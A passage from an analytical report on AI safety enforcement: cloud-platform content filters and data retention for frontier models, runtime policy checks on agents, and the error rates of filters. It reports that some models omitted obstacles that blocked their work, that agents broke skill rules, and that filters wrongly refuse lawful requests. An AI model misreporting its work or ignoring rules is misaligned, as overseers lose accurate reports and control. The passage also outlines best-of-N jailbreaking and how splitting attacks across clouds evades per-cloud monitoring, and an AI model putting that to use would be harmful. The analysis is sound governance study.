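The hospital can correct only its own guardrail without permission. In AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, two AWS engineers concede that safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need". Their examples of legitimate need include police analysts who review threats and health workers who process crisis notes. They advise checking whether the model maker permits the use, then testing several models on realistic data. Some model makers grant exceptions, but the engineers describe no way to contest a particular refusal.

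The contract does offer a way to contest a suspension. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces an August 2025 version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, which let Anthropic suspend a customer it "reasonably believes" is breaking its usage policy. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. If 45 days of informal talks fail, either side can go to arbitration, in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else. Arbitration in another city, with no prospect of compensation, is rarely worthwhile for a small hospital.

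Anthropic's Mythos models share an underlying model with the Fable versions but lack some of their safeguards, and only a few approved partners can use them. The answer to the security team's question therefore depends partly on who is asking, which a classifier can't determine from the prompt. Amy Herzog, AWS's security chief, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the guardrails' most important objective is to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. AWS's testers helped Anthropic improve the guardrails. Herzog also wants defenders to have these models, but a company that puts stopping adversaries first will tend to refuse requests when it can't tell them from defenders.

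### How Bedrock's terms changed during 2026

Anthropic calls its most capable models Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rules for these models "follow the model" onto every cloud that offers it. The main rule is that prompts and answers must be stored for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that judges each prompt separately can't detect the pattern.

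When Fable 5 reached Bedrock on 9 June 2026, customers had to turn on a setting called provider_data_share to use it, which let AWS pass their prompts and answers to Anthropic. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". Bedrock had previously kept such data away from model makers, and many companies had chosen it for that reason. Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, wrote that "the broker is now a passthrough". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German user who called the change a "deal breaker", and a customer with health data who doubted that an existing privacy agreement with AWS would cover Anthropic.

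Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US export control directive. Fable 5 was back by 5 July, when Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reported a successful test with provider_data_share still turned on.

The terms were different on 1 September. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* describes a developer switching an account from provider_data_share to a new setting, aws_review. Under this setting AWS keeps the data, its own staff do any human review, and Anthropic receives no content. AWS now applies the same terms to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and no longer shares content with model makers even if a customer has left the old setting on.

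The switch therefore happened between 5 July and 1 September. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* has no entry about the new terms up to 24 August, but this is weak evidence that they came later, because it has no entry about the June terms either. Customer complaints are a plausible cause, since unhappy customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which remained available without data sharing. The return from the export dispute may also have given the companies a chance to renegotiate.

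The new arrangement protects customers' data better, but AWS staff now decide whether a prompt breaks rules that Anthropic wrote, much as banks apply Mastercard's rules to shops. AWS promises not to share the content with Anthropic, but its retention and abuse pages don't explain whether it shares its findings. Review by the cloud company may also weaken the case for retention. If an attacker splits 300 variations of a prompt equally among three clouds, and each cloud reviews only its own traffic, each sees only 100.

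### Which page should a customer believe?

AWS's documents are also inconsistent with one another, which matters because a customer's privacy officer has few other sources. The current US version of AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS may review Fable data "on any request". The abuse detection page for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service for European customers, limits potential human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged.

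The difference is probably not regional, because the European cloud's version of AWS's *Data retention* contains the same "on any request" wording as the American page. The two statements are compatible if AWS means that a classifier could flag any request. But the wording could also mean that staff may read ordinary prompts at random, which would be very different for a hospital.

Storage periods also vary. AWS promises to keep data for "up to" 30 days, while Anthropic requires "at least" 30 days, with longer storage for safety investigations and legal duties. The European pages omit Fable 5.2, either because that cloud doesn't offer it or because nobody has updated them.

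In June, AWS's *Data retention* also listed the older model, Opus 4.8, among those whose data AWS keeps, but stated a few lines later that AWS does not keep Opus 4.8's answers when it fills in for Fable 5. The current US page states that AWS keeps no Opus 4.8 data.

According to the European abuse page, eligible customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme can use Fable models with no data retention until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will again keep all their traffic for up to 30 days. AWS (2026) describes the programme as a joint project with Anthropic that will let customers keep the data in a cloud environment they control. Anthropic limits the temporary exemption to customers' internal business applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude, and can withdraw it. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply.

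Anthropic's page on Covered Models doesn't list the eligibility conditions. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts suitable organisations, and others can ask through a form. The US version of AWS's page sends customers to AWS, while the European version sends them to Anthropic. A small clinic has the same duty of confidentiality as a large hospital group but is less likely to have an account manager at either company.

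Customers also have to control whether their own staff turn on aws_review. A developer with the right permissions can do so with one command, and AWS offered no on-screen control for it at launch. Administrators can block the setting across an organisation, but Farris complained in June that AWS had publicised the model heavily and barely mentioned the block. Some of the activity appeared in a separate log that customers' security alerts might not cover.

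### Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys existing controls on AI models in use, covering Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. It sorts twenty mechanisms into three groups. Six monitor use, for example by counting what each customer consumes. Seven verify records, for example by signing them cryptographically. Seven enforce limits, through filters, access controls and ways to shut off a service.

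Ansari gave each mechanism a readiness score:

| Score | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major provider has the technology in commercial use | 15 |
| 2 | The technology exists and needs two to three years of integration | 2 |
| 3 | Key parts are missing, and research may take five to ten years | 2 |
| 4 | Only an academic idea | 1 |

A mechanism can score 1 and still not stop determined people. Output filtering scores 1, but Ansari judged it adequate against only two of the study's twelve kinds of adversary, both with few resources.

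Ansari assigned the scores alone. A second person then scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. It was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, a level researchers usually call substantial, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Ansari notes that with so few items, changing one score would move the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody rechecked the judgements about adversaries.

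Most of the evidence comes from the vendors' own documents, which Ansari searched by keyword. AWS's guide alone is about 4,800 pages. These documents can show that a control exists, but they are weak evidence of how it behaves. They also go out of date quickly, as Bedrock's pages show. Ansari's copies date from 22 May, before the Fable terms appeared.

Ansari's decision to leave out Microsoft's Azure is harder to defend. Ansari treats Azure as OpenAI's service with Microsoft's business controls added, and so expects few new findings there. But those controls include the face blur that De Angeli ran into, which determined the answer.

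Two of Ansari's findings depend much less on the scores. The clearer one is that "output filtering" refers to a different product at each vendor:

| Company | What Ansari counts as output filtering | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | A paid filter, Bedrock Guardrails | The customer |
| Anthropic | Checks on Anthropic's servers, backed by slowdowns, suspension and termination | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | A free moderation service | The developer, whose program has to call it |
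| Google | Filters for four kinds of harm, each with five strictness settings, and fixed filters for child abuse material and personal data | The customer for the four, Google for the fixed ones |

The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it lists only one of each company's several products. AWS also runs compulsory abuse detection, and OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. A fairer comparison would put optional tools and compulsory checks in separate tables. The companies would then look more alike, but a customer or regulator who read only "output filtering" would still not know whether a company meant an optional tool or a compulsory check.

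Ansari's other finding is that a hosted request must satisfy both the platform's rules and the model maker's, so the combined rules are stricter than either company's policy alone. Google, for instance, checks images sent to Anthropic's models with its own classifier for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters. Ansari also judged that a platform could use ten of the twenty mechanisms as a main tool of enforcement, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for an industry that regulates itself. Those are one person's judgements, but platforms have a clear advantage because every request already passes through their computers.

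### One model on three clouds

The hospital could also rent Fable from Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's usage policy would stay the same, but another company might hold the data.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud, Google-managed | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that processes the data | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Storage of prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | 60 days, according to Ansari | At least 30 days |
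| How the customer accepts retention | A setting for an account or project in each region | Consent to a safety addendum | Separately for each Azure subscription |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which also shows that terms can differ within the same cloud. AWS sells access to Claude through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data. Google offers one version that it manages and one that Anthropic manages.

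Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum requires 60 days of logging for designated models, regardless of the model maker's own practice. Ansari lists Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and Claude Opus from version 4.7 onwards as designated models, but in one passage limits the rule to dual-use contexts, meaning work that could help attackers as well as defenders. If Ansari is right, a hospital that picks Opus 4.8 to avoid retention would succeed on Bedrock but might not on Google. The date of Google's terms is uncertain because Ansari's copies supposedly predate the launch of Fable 5, yet the paper lists Fable as covered. Google's ordinary abuse monitoring also has a 90-day tier, and Ansari doesn't explain whether it records the same things as the 60-day logging.

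Microsoft's arrangements differ more by model than by region. The default filters and approval process described earlier cover the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts on Azure. For Claude, Anthropic processes the data, and a customer with zero retention must create a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model. An exemption Microsoft has granted for other models may not extend to Claude.

Data retention can also vary by model maker within one cloud. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, but for Fable it keeps everything unless the customer has an exemption. AWS operates the storage in both cases, so the difference probably comes from the model makers' conditions.

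### Testing one model through several platforms

Documents can show how platforms differ in storage, but differences in refusals have to be measured. Ansari asserts, without testing it, that refusals of the same request differ between platforms. A test would be fairly simple, because a model's trained refusals should be the same wherever it runs. If the same version refuses a prompt on one cloud and consistently answers it on another, the likely cause is something the platform added.

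De Angeli's comparison worked this way. It is convincing for faces, but a single picture provides no evidence about other subjects and cannot establish a rate.

A larger test would need the same model version, instructions and default settings on every platform. It would also have to repeat each prompt, since a model's answer can vary between attempts. If a platform's extra filter wrongly blocks 1% of lawful requests, a tester needs about 300 lawful prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one such block, and far more to estimate the rate well. Testers should also record fallback answers separately, because a hospital that receives Opus 4.8's answer has neither been refused nor received Fable's answer.

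The AWS engineers already recommend that customers measure how often models refuse, in which categories, and whether small changes in wording change the result. They suggest comparing different models on Bedrock. A company that uses two clouds could also run the same tests on one model across both to see whether its refusals differ between them, which neither cloud provider can easily find out alone.

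### Could a law require "output filtering"?

Suppose a legislature required every AI service to have output filtering. AWS could cite Guardrails, which a customer may never turn on, and OpenAI could cite a moderation service that a developer's program may never call. Anthropic could cite server-side checks that run whether or not the customer wants them. All three could reasonably argue that they had complied, but users of their customers' products would have very different protection. Ansari concludes that lawmakers would have to work out such a rule separately for each design.

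A law can describe what a control must do without naming a product. For example, it could require a check that runs on every answer and that customers can't turn off. A hospital summarising crisis notes might then have no way to get a lawful exception, so the rule would need an exemption procedure. The platform companies would probably design that procedure.

A law can also set required results, as the Chinese standard does by limiting both missed refusals and wrongful ones. Under such a rule, a refusal counts the same whether it comes from the model or a filter. But the tester has to decide which version of the service to test. Google's four adjustable filters, with five settings each, allow 625 combinations, before counting a second model or cloud. A regulator could test the defaults and make customers responsible for any changes. That seems workable for large companies, but small ones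 would have to judge settings they may not understand.

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images does not require one particular control, but it still has to assign responsibility. If a model maker relies on the cloud provider's image check and the cloud provider relies on the model to refuse such requests, each can call its own safeguard adequate even though prohibited images can get past both.

### The case for several layers

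Defenders of layered checks can answer that a gap in one layer is the best reason to have another. Ansari notes that a model maker can't disable the platform's monitoring. Layers also fail in different ways. Retraining a model on new examples can remove its trained refusals, but separate classifiers, usage limits and account suspensions still work unless the person retraining it also controls the platform.

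The argument for several layers is strongest when they have different information. The model has access to the conversation, the platform can compare hundreds of requests from one account, and the hospital knows which staff work in security. The 30-day retention rule adds information that even an accurate prompt filter can't supply. A second classifier trained on similar examples adds much less.

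Adding filters blocks more lawful requests, even when the filters make independent mistakes. Suppose a filter stops 75% of forbidden requests and wrongly stops 5% of lawful ones, and that 40 of 1,000 requests are forbidden. The filter catches 30 of them and blocks 48 lawful requests. Three such filters in a row would catch about 39 forbidden requests and block about 137 lawful ones. The two extra filters stop nine more breaches and refuse 89 more lawful requests, so they are worth having only if a missed breach does roughly nine or ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That ratio is plausible for requests for help attacking hospital networks, but not for questions about whether someone in a photograph is smiling.

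No company in the chain is well placed to make this calculation for all of it. Anthropic can measure its classifiers and AWS its own checks, and each can reasonably accept a 5% error rate. Only the hospital sees all the refusals, which arrive as error messages, successful responses marked "refusal" or answers from a weaker model, and it controls only one of the filters.

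## AI agents: rules enforced by orchestration software

If a filter made a mistake, the hospital that asked Claude Fable about its patient portal could lose only an answer. An AI agent given the same question might also change the portal's settings or email a supplier, so software that enforces rules on agents has to check their actions, often before anyone has looked at them.

### Where the software can check a rule

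Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A language model reads a customer's message and proposes a step, such as looking up the order or paying a refund. The model can't carry out the step itself, so the orchestration software, which holds the login details for the shop's systems, runs the requested tool, returns the result to the model and records what happened.

Orchestration software can compare a request with a rule and refuse it before the tool runs. It can also inspect the result afterwards and perhaps undo the action, or judge each request against everything the agent has done so far. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes systems that combine permission and budget checks before an action with validation and rollback after it. AWS sells checks of both kinds, and its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026)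 describes guardrails that also examine the output of actions a policy has already allowed. Checking output can keep a customer's address out of the agent's reply, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that where a check runs determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block. A check on the refund tool receives a customer number and an amount, but probably not the conversation that explains why the customer deserves the money.

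### A refund limit without a memory

The shop lets the agent refund each customer at most $100 a day. A programmer could write this rule as a check that allows a refund of amount r if r ≤ 100. But if one customer complains three times on the same day, the agent could refund them up to $300, because the check looks at each refund separately.

| Refund request | Check on this refund alone | Already refunded today | Check on the day's total |
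|---|---|---|---|
| $40 for a late parcel | allows | $0 | allows |
| $40 for a scratched cup | allows | $40 | allows |
| $40 for a missing lid | allows | $80 | blocks |

The correct check needs the sum S of the day's earlier refunds to that customer, and allows a refund only if S + r ≤ 100. The first check allows $120 in total, even though it judges each refund correctly. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent makes three $90 purchases. Each is under the $100 single-purchase limit, but together they exceed the $250 daily limit. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the rule depends on information that no single purchase contains.

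The same failure can happen when software does check the total but does so too early. In another of their examples, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The software checks when the documents show $210,000, and a later document adds $75,000, taking the total over the limit. Moving the check to the end would fix this case, but timing the checks gets harder when a workflow has limits on several quantities that become final at different times.

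A check that keeps a record of earlier steps can also escalate cases when the rule doesn't require it. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application with four apparent problems, under a policy that requires escalation for three or more. Software components correct an address, remove a duplicate and judge a third discrepancy to be minor, so the final check counts one problem and doesn't escalate. They treat this as a violation and propose recounting from the original evidence. But they also say that removing a true duplicate is only fixing an error. If the address correction was also right, two real problems remained and the policy didn't require escalation. A crude recount of the original evidence would then have sent the application to a senior underwriter unnecessarily.

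If two agents each handle a $60 refund for the same customer at the same moment, both may read a refund total of $0 and pay, even if the combined $120 exceeds the limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes that the payment system update the total in the same operation as the payment. If the payment service stops responding halfway through, it is unclear whether the customer got the money. Counting that refund may wrongly block the next one, while leaving it out may let total refunds exceed the limit.

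Some products already keep totals. According to the same paper, Omnigent can refuse a request or ask for approval based on how much a session or user has spent so far. The shop would still have to define its own total for refunds per customer and decide when a "day" begins.

Memory also allows narrower permissions. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A simple list of permitted tools has to let the agent read transactions and send any amount to anyone. The agent learns the right recipient and amount only after reading the transaction history, so a policy has to store that result to restrict the payment to that person and amount.

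### Three designs for turning written rules into checks

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file that accompanies an agent and lists its rules. Each rule specifies the actor, action, resource and condition, and whether to allow the action, deny it or escalate it to a person. Exceptions need a named approver and an expiry date. A card also sets what the company must log and for how long, and links its contents to frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. Mavračić intends the cards to prevent problems such as "policy drift", where deployed settings diverge from documented duties.

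Version numbers make it easy to see when someone changed a rule. The validator checks a card's form, for instance that its expiry date isn't before its start date and that its log retention period is at least as long as the interval between reviews. It would accept a refund limit of $1,000 even if the shop's policy was $100. Mavračić offers example cards for finance, health care and defence, but the listed contributions don't include a test of whether a card matches the rule behind it.

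Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *VIGIL*. Their system enforces the written rules that come with "skills", packages of instructions and tools that companies publish for agents. A language model translates the rules into formal statements, such as "validate a file before using it". The software then compares each proposed action with the ordered record of earlier ones, blocks any action that would break a statement, and identifies the step at fault.

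The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled themselves. The agent broke a rule in 72 of them. They compared VIGIL with a language model that judged each whole run, and with two earlier systems, AgentSpec and Progent, that judge one proposed action at a time.

| | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, on 80 compliant runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
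| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The two systems that check each action separately caught about half of the violations. Progent also raised an alarm on most of the compliant runs, because it turned each policy into a narrow list of permitted actions and rejected anything else. AgentSpec did almost as well as VIGIL on two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, so memory helps much only with rules that depend on earlier actions.

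Precision would be lower in ordinary use, because violations would be rarer than in the test runs, nearly half of which contained one. If only 40 runs in 1,000 contained a violation and the error rates stayed the same, VIGIL would catch about 38 of them and raise false alarms on 96 compliant runs, so about seven alarms in ten would be wrong. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since the researchers chose runs in which a rule was relevant, and many ordinary runs do not involve one.

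One false alarm came from a rule about "bulk" calendar changes. The translation omitted "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. Palumbo and colleagues warned about this kind of dropped condition in their work on formal policies. The missed violations involved steps that never appeared in the record of the agent's tool calls.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs of skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Anthropic, with simulated versions of outside tools. It raised 44 alarms, of which the researchers confirmed 34. A Databricks skill required agents to stop if a program was out of date, but related skills didn't repeat the instruction, and the agent went ahead. An agent using a Microsoft skill overwrote a file despite instructions never to do so. Nothing enforced the written rule in either case. NVIDIA acknowledged a fault in its skills, which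 set no limit on resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors.

### Checking privacy law while the agent works

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) uses checks that take earlier events into account for four duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An agent must have prior consent to use data where the law requires consent, use data only for declared purposes, use no more of it than those purposes require, and not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for its deletion.

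The monitor labels every message and tool call with its purpose and the kinds of personal data it contains. If a customer tells a shopping agent, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," the monitor ignores the claim and checks whether the shop's own system has recorded consent. If it hasn't, the monitor blocks the marketing email.

The researchers tested four agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank, with requests designed to provoke violations. Without a monitor, the agents broke the consent rule in up to 100% of attempts. With perfectly accurate labels, the monitor stopped every violation, which mostly confirms that the rules work as written. When they randomly removed 10% of the labels, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the duty. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, the monitor blocked up to 16% of harmless conversations. When they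 raised each error rate to 25%, these maximums rose to 33% and 24%.

Kahani and colleagues used simple pattern matching to produce the labels, so the tests don't show how accurate labelling would be with real customers. They recommend that companies refuse when a label is ambiguous, which would reduce missed violations and increase wrongful refusals. A cruder keyword filter wrongly blocked 98% of the bank agent's ordinary conversations, because a bank has to ask for the identity details on the filter's list.

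The law also leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a violation. The researchers gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge the unmonitored violations independently. It agreed with their test on 88% of them overall but on only 71% of those involving consent, partly because it's debatable when a message through a customer support channel needs separate consent. Their consent rule exempts only purposes the company has marked as legitimate interests. European law also allows data use on other grounds, such as carrying out a contract, so a company that copied the rule without adding them could block lawful uses.

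### Which duties software can test

The GDPR monitor leaves out impact assessments, breach notifications and records of processing, because these are duties of the organisation and not of one conversation. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a general way to sort duties. A rule suits a check during operation if the software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise, applying it takes little judgement, and a later review would come too late. Koch applies this to an agent that buys supplies for a company:

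| Requirement | Can software enforce it as the agent works? | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Order only from approved suppliers | Yes, by checking a list | Deciding who belongs on the list |
| Get human approval above €5,000 | Yes, by checking the amount and the approval | Judging whether the purchase makes sense |
| Use only the systems the task needs | Mostly, by limiting the agent's access | Deciding what the task needs |
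| Make every action traceable | Yes for recording | Reading the records |
| Rank suppliers fairly and explainably | No | Designing the ranking, auditing it and hearing complaints |

The last column, which goes slightly beyond Koch, shows that even the easy rules depend on earlier decisions by people. Koch's method is a proposal without an experimental test. Fairness and proportionality are hard to code because they require someone to weigh one consideration against another. A programmer can substitute something measurable, such as the share of orders going to small suppliers, but that changes the rule, much as the bankruptcy tools did when they replaced a court's standard with the poverty line.

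The AI Act requires automatic logs, and it requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) connects the logging requirement to the record that orchestration software already keeps, which fits well. The paper also argues that having a person approve or reject a proposed action, and logging the decision, is "precisely" the human oversight the Act envisions. This claim is harder to accept, because the log doesn't show whether the person understood the request. Kurady and colleagues cite research finding that reviewers often rely too heavily on automated recommendations.

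*SARC* (2026) turns law into software in steps. A legal article becomes an obligation, then a technical constraint, then a runtime check. It notes that legal scholars dispute the first step, and it takes the interpretation as given. Any error in that interpretation carries through every later step, however good the engineering. Nannini and colleagues add that other EU laws, including the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, can apply to an agent at the same time as the AI Act, so a company may need several contested interpretations for one action.

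A monitor also cannot fully enforce every clear rule. It can stop a refund that lacks approval, but if the rule is "send a receipt after every refund", it can only report at the end that the receipt is missing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines such limits formally and adds that agents' actions may be irreversible and that software may misjudge whether a rule applies. Its guarantees assume that those judgements are correct, so a certified monitor can still be wrong about whether an email is marketing.

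### What the commercial products enforce

Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all document some form of permission control for agents' actions. The controls differ in what they treat as permission. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, compared vendors' public documents in November 2026:

| Product | What one "yes" covers | Where the decision comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | One tool call | An approval service |
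| OpenAI Codex | One command, or a category of commands for a session | The user, or sometimes an automated reviewer |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Every tool call that matches a rule | Configurable allow, ask and deny rules |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | A tool call that satisfies a policy | Software, without a person's consent |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (a design) | One exact action, with an expiry date | An approval chain |

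A company could therefore change its effective rule by changing its supplier. If its policy is that "an agent needs approval to place an order", and it moves from a product that asks about every order to one that asks once per session, managers will see far fewer orders even though the policy's wording hasn't changed. Majid proposes that the company keep its own records of exactly what it approved, outside any vendor's agent, and require a new decision if, for example, the delivery address changes. Majid has published the design and a list of 13 tests for it, but no working system yet.

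According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a customer's security or compliance staff write the rules, and a gateway outside the agent's code checks each of the agent's tool requests against them before the tool runs. Staff can write the rules in ordinary English, which the service converts into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. By default, the gateway refuses any request that no rule permits, and a prohibition overrides a permission (AWS News Feed, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, 2026).

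With these defaults, forgetting a permission blocks the agent from work it should be doing, which staff will notice. A forgotten prohibition matters only if some permission is too broad, but then the agent can do something it shouldn't without causing an error or a complaint. Staff who can't read Cedar also have to trust the conversion from English, the step where VIGIL lost the word "bulk".

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" for actions that pass through the gateway. Majid's review identifies two qualifications. First, customers can run a policy in log-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it. This is useful for testing a new rule, but a regulator who asked only whether a company had a policy would not learn whether it was being enforced. Second, the policy check covers tool calls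 but not requests for prompts or stored resources, although other access controls may apply to those.

The other large platforms publish less about how they decide. Majid found that Microsoft's Agent 365 manages agents' identities and the tools available to them, OpenAI's Workspace Agents offers role-based access, approval steps and logs, and Salesforce's Agentforce lets customers export records of sessions. Customers can read the rules they wrote and, on Workspace Agents and Agentforce, some record of what the agents did. A regulator can read the public documents but would have to ask the customer what its settings are, what they were in the past and whether enforcement was on. The written agreements that the AI Act will require between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers could secure access to this information, if the parties include a term for it.

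Vendors also set defaults through the instructions they give a model inside a product. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model in Codex goes ahead on sensible assumptions but waits for the user before consequential decisions. The user didn't write that rule, and it doesn't define which decisions are consequential. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that in two tests its newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. An auditor who tested the models without those instructions would get different results than Codex users do.

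Neither Li and colleagues nor Kahani and colleagues tested how well AgentCore's policy engine or the controls in Agent 365 work. Kahani and colleagues' trial of Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data, comes closest to an independent test of a vendor's product. Presidio wrongly blocked at most 2% of harmless conversations, but it let through nearly all the consent violations because it examines each message separately. It is designed to recognise personal data, so this result is a reason not to rely on it for consent, but doesn't show that it detects personal data poorly.

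### Platforms that refuse outside agents

The shop's software can govern only the agent that the shop runs. Customers may send their own agents, and some platforms have tried to keep those agents out. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can shop for users logged in to Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

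Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a district court found that Amazon would probably win, because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The court ordered Perplexity to stop, which gave Amazon's refusal legal force.

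The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order, then cancelled it on 4 August. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, the court reasoned that the person using the assistant is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The court also thought an injunction would burden Perplexity and hold back a new technology. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited the ruling to the facts before it and set no general principle for AI agents. The case has gone back to the district court. The ruling rejects one legal basis for excluding the assistant, but it doesn't seem to require Amazon to admit the assistant.

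Some of Amazon's objections concern real risks. An agent inside a customer's account can see orders and addresses, and it could mistakenly buy the wrong thing or expose private data. Requiring agents to identify themselves is a reasonable safety rule, because a store that can't tell agents from people can't apply extra checks to them. Amazon also complained that the assistant worsened the shopping experience and forced it to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers. Its safety and commercial interests are hard to separate here, since an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product doesn't look at advertisements. In the earlier model of when to block, a store may gain by refusing an agent that it believes to be harmless, as Epic may have gained by refusing Particle's customers.

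*Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues against such refusals. Besides Amazon, it criticises Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack. Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using Slack data, while it negotiated preferential access to data on other platforms. Protecting confidential messages is a good reason to restrict copying. But if a company's own managers want Glean to search their staff's messages, Salesforce is overriding the customer whose secrets are at stake. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from open access.

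Boulos wants people to have a legal right to reach their data and the systems they depend on with whatever tools they choose. The ACCESS Act, a bill in the US Congress, would partly do this by requiring large platforms to provide interfaces through which outside agents could examine and perhaps remove a user's personal data. It wouldn't settle whether an agent may shop. A narrower rule could require agents to identify themselves and forbid stores to refuse them for that reason alone, while letting stores block an agent that causes harm. Card networks already require merchants to accept valid cards, which is a step toward such a rule if the requirement covers cards presented by software. The store would still decide what counts as harm, so an excluded agent's maker would need some way to challenge the decision.

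## Audits and appeals: how often enforcers are wrong

Perplexity had lawyers and an appeals court to hear its dispute with Amazon. Most people refused by a filter have neither, and the few cases that become public don't show how many others there are. Auditors and appeal bodies have produced figures, but the share of appeals that succeed is not the share of all decisions that are wrong.

### A filter that is 99% accurate and usually wrong

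Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests to an AI service, and 1,000 of them break a rule. The service's filter catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests.

| | Filter flags | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Lawful | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter classifies 99% of requests correctly, but only 950 of its 10,940 flags (under 9%) are right. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

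Catching more breaches would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Even if the filter caught all 1,000, still only 9% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful requests instead of 1%, almost half of its flags would be right. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the reasoning to software that predicts violent crime.

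The 50 missed breaches are much harder to find than the wrong flags. A reviewer reading allowed requests at random would need to read nearly 20,000 to expect to find one. A company's logs alone aren't enough, because they record how many requests the filter blocked, not how many it should have blocked. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) explains that measuring an error rate requires examples with known labels or a sample that someone has judged independently.

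### What audits of commercial filters found

Auditors usually test filters on collections in which about half the items are harmful. This lets them measure false positive and false negative rates without reading thousands of ordinary requests, but it doesn't show what share of flags would be wrong in real use.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five services that websites can use to detect hate speech. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, and the companies may have changed their services since. On 50,000 online comments, half of them hateful, the results were:

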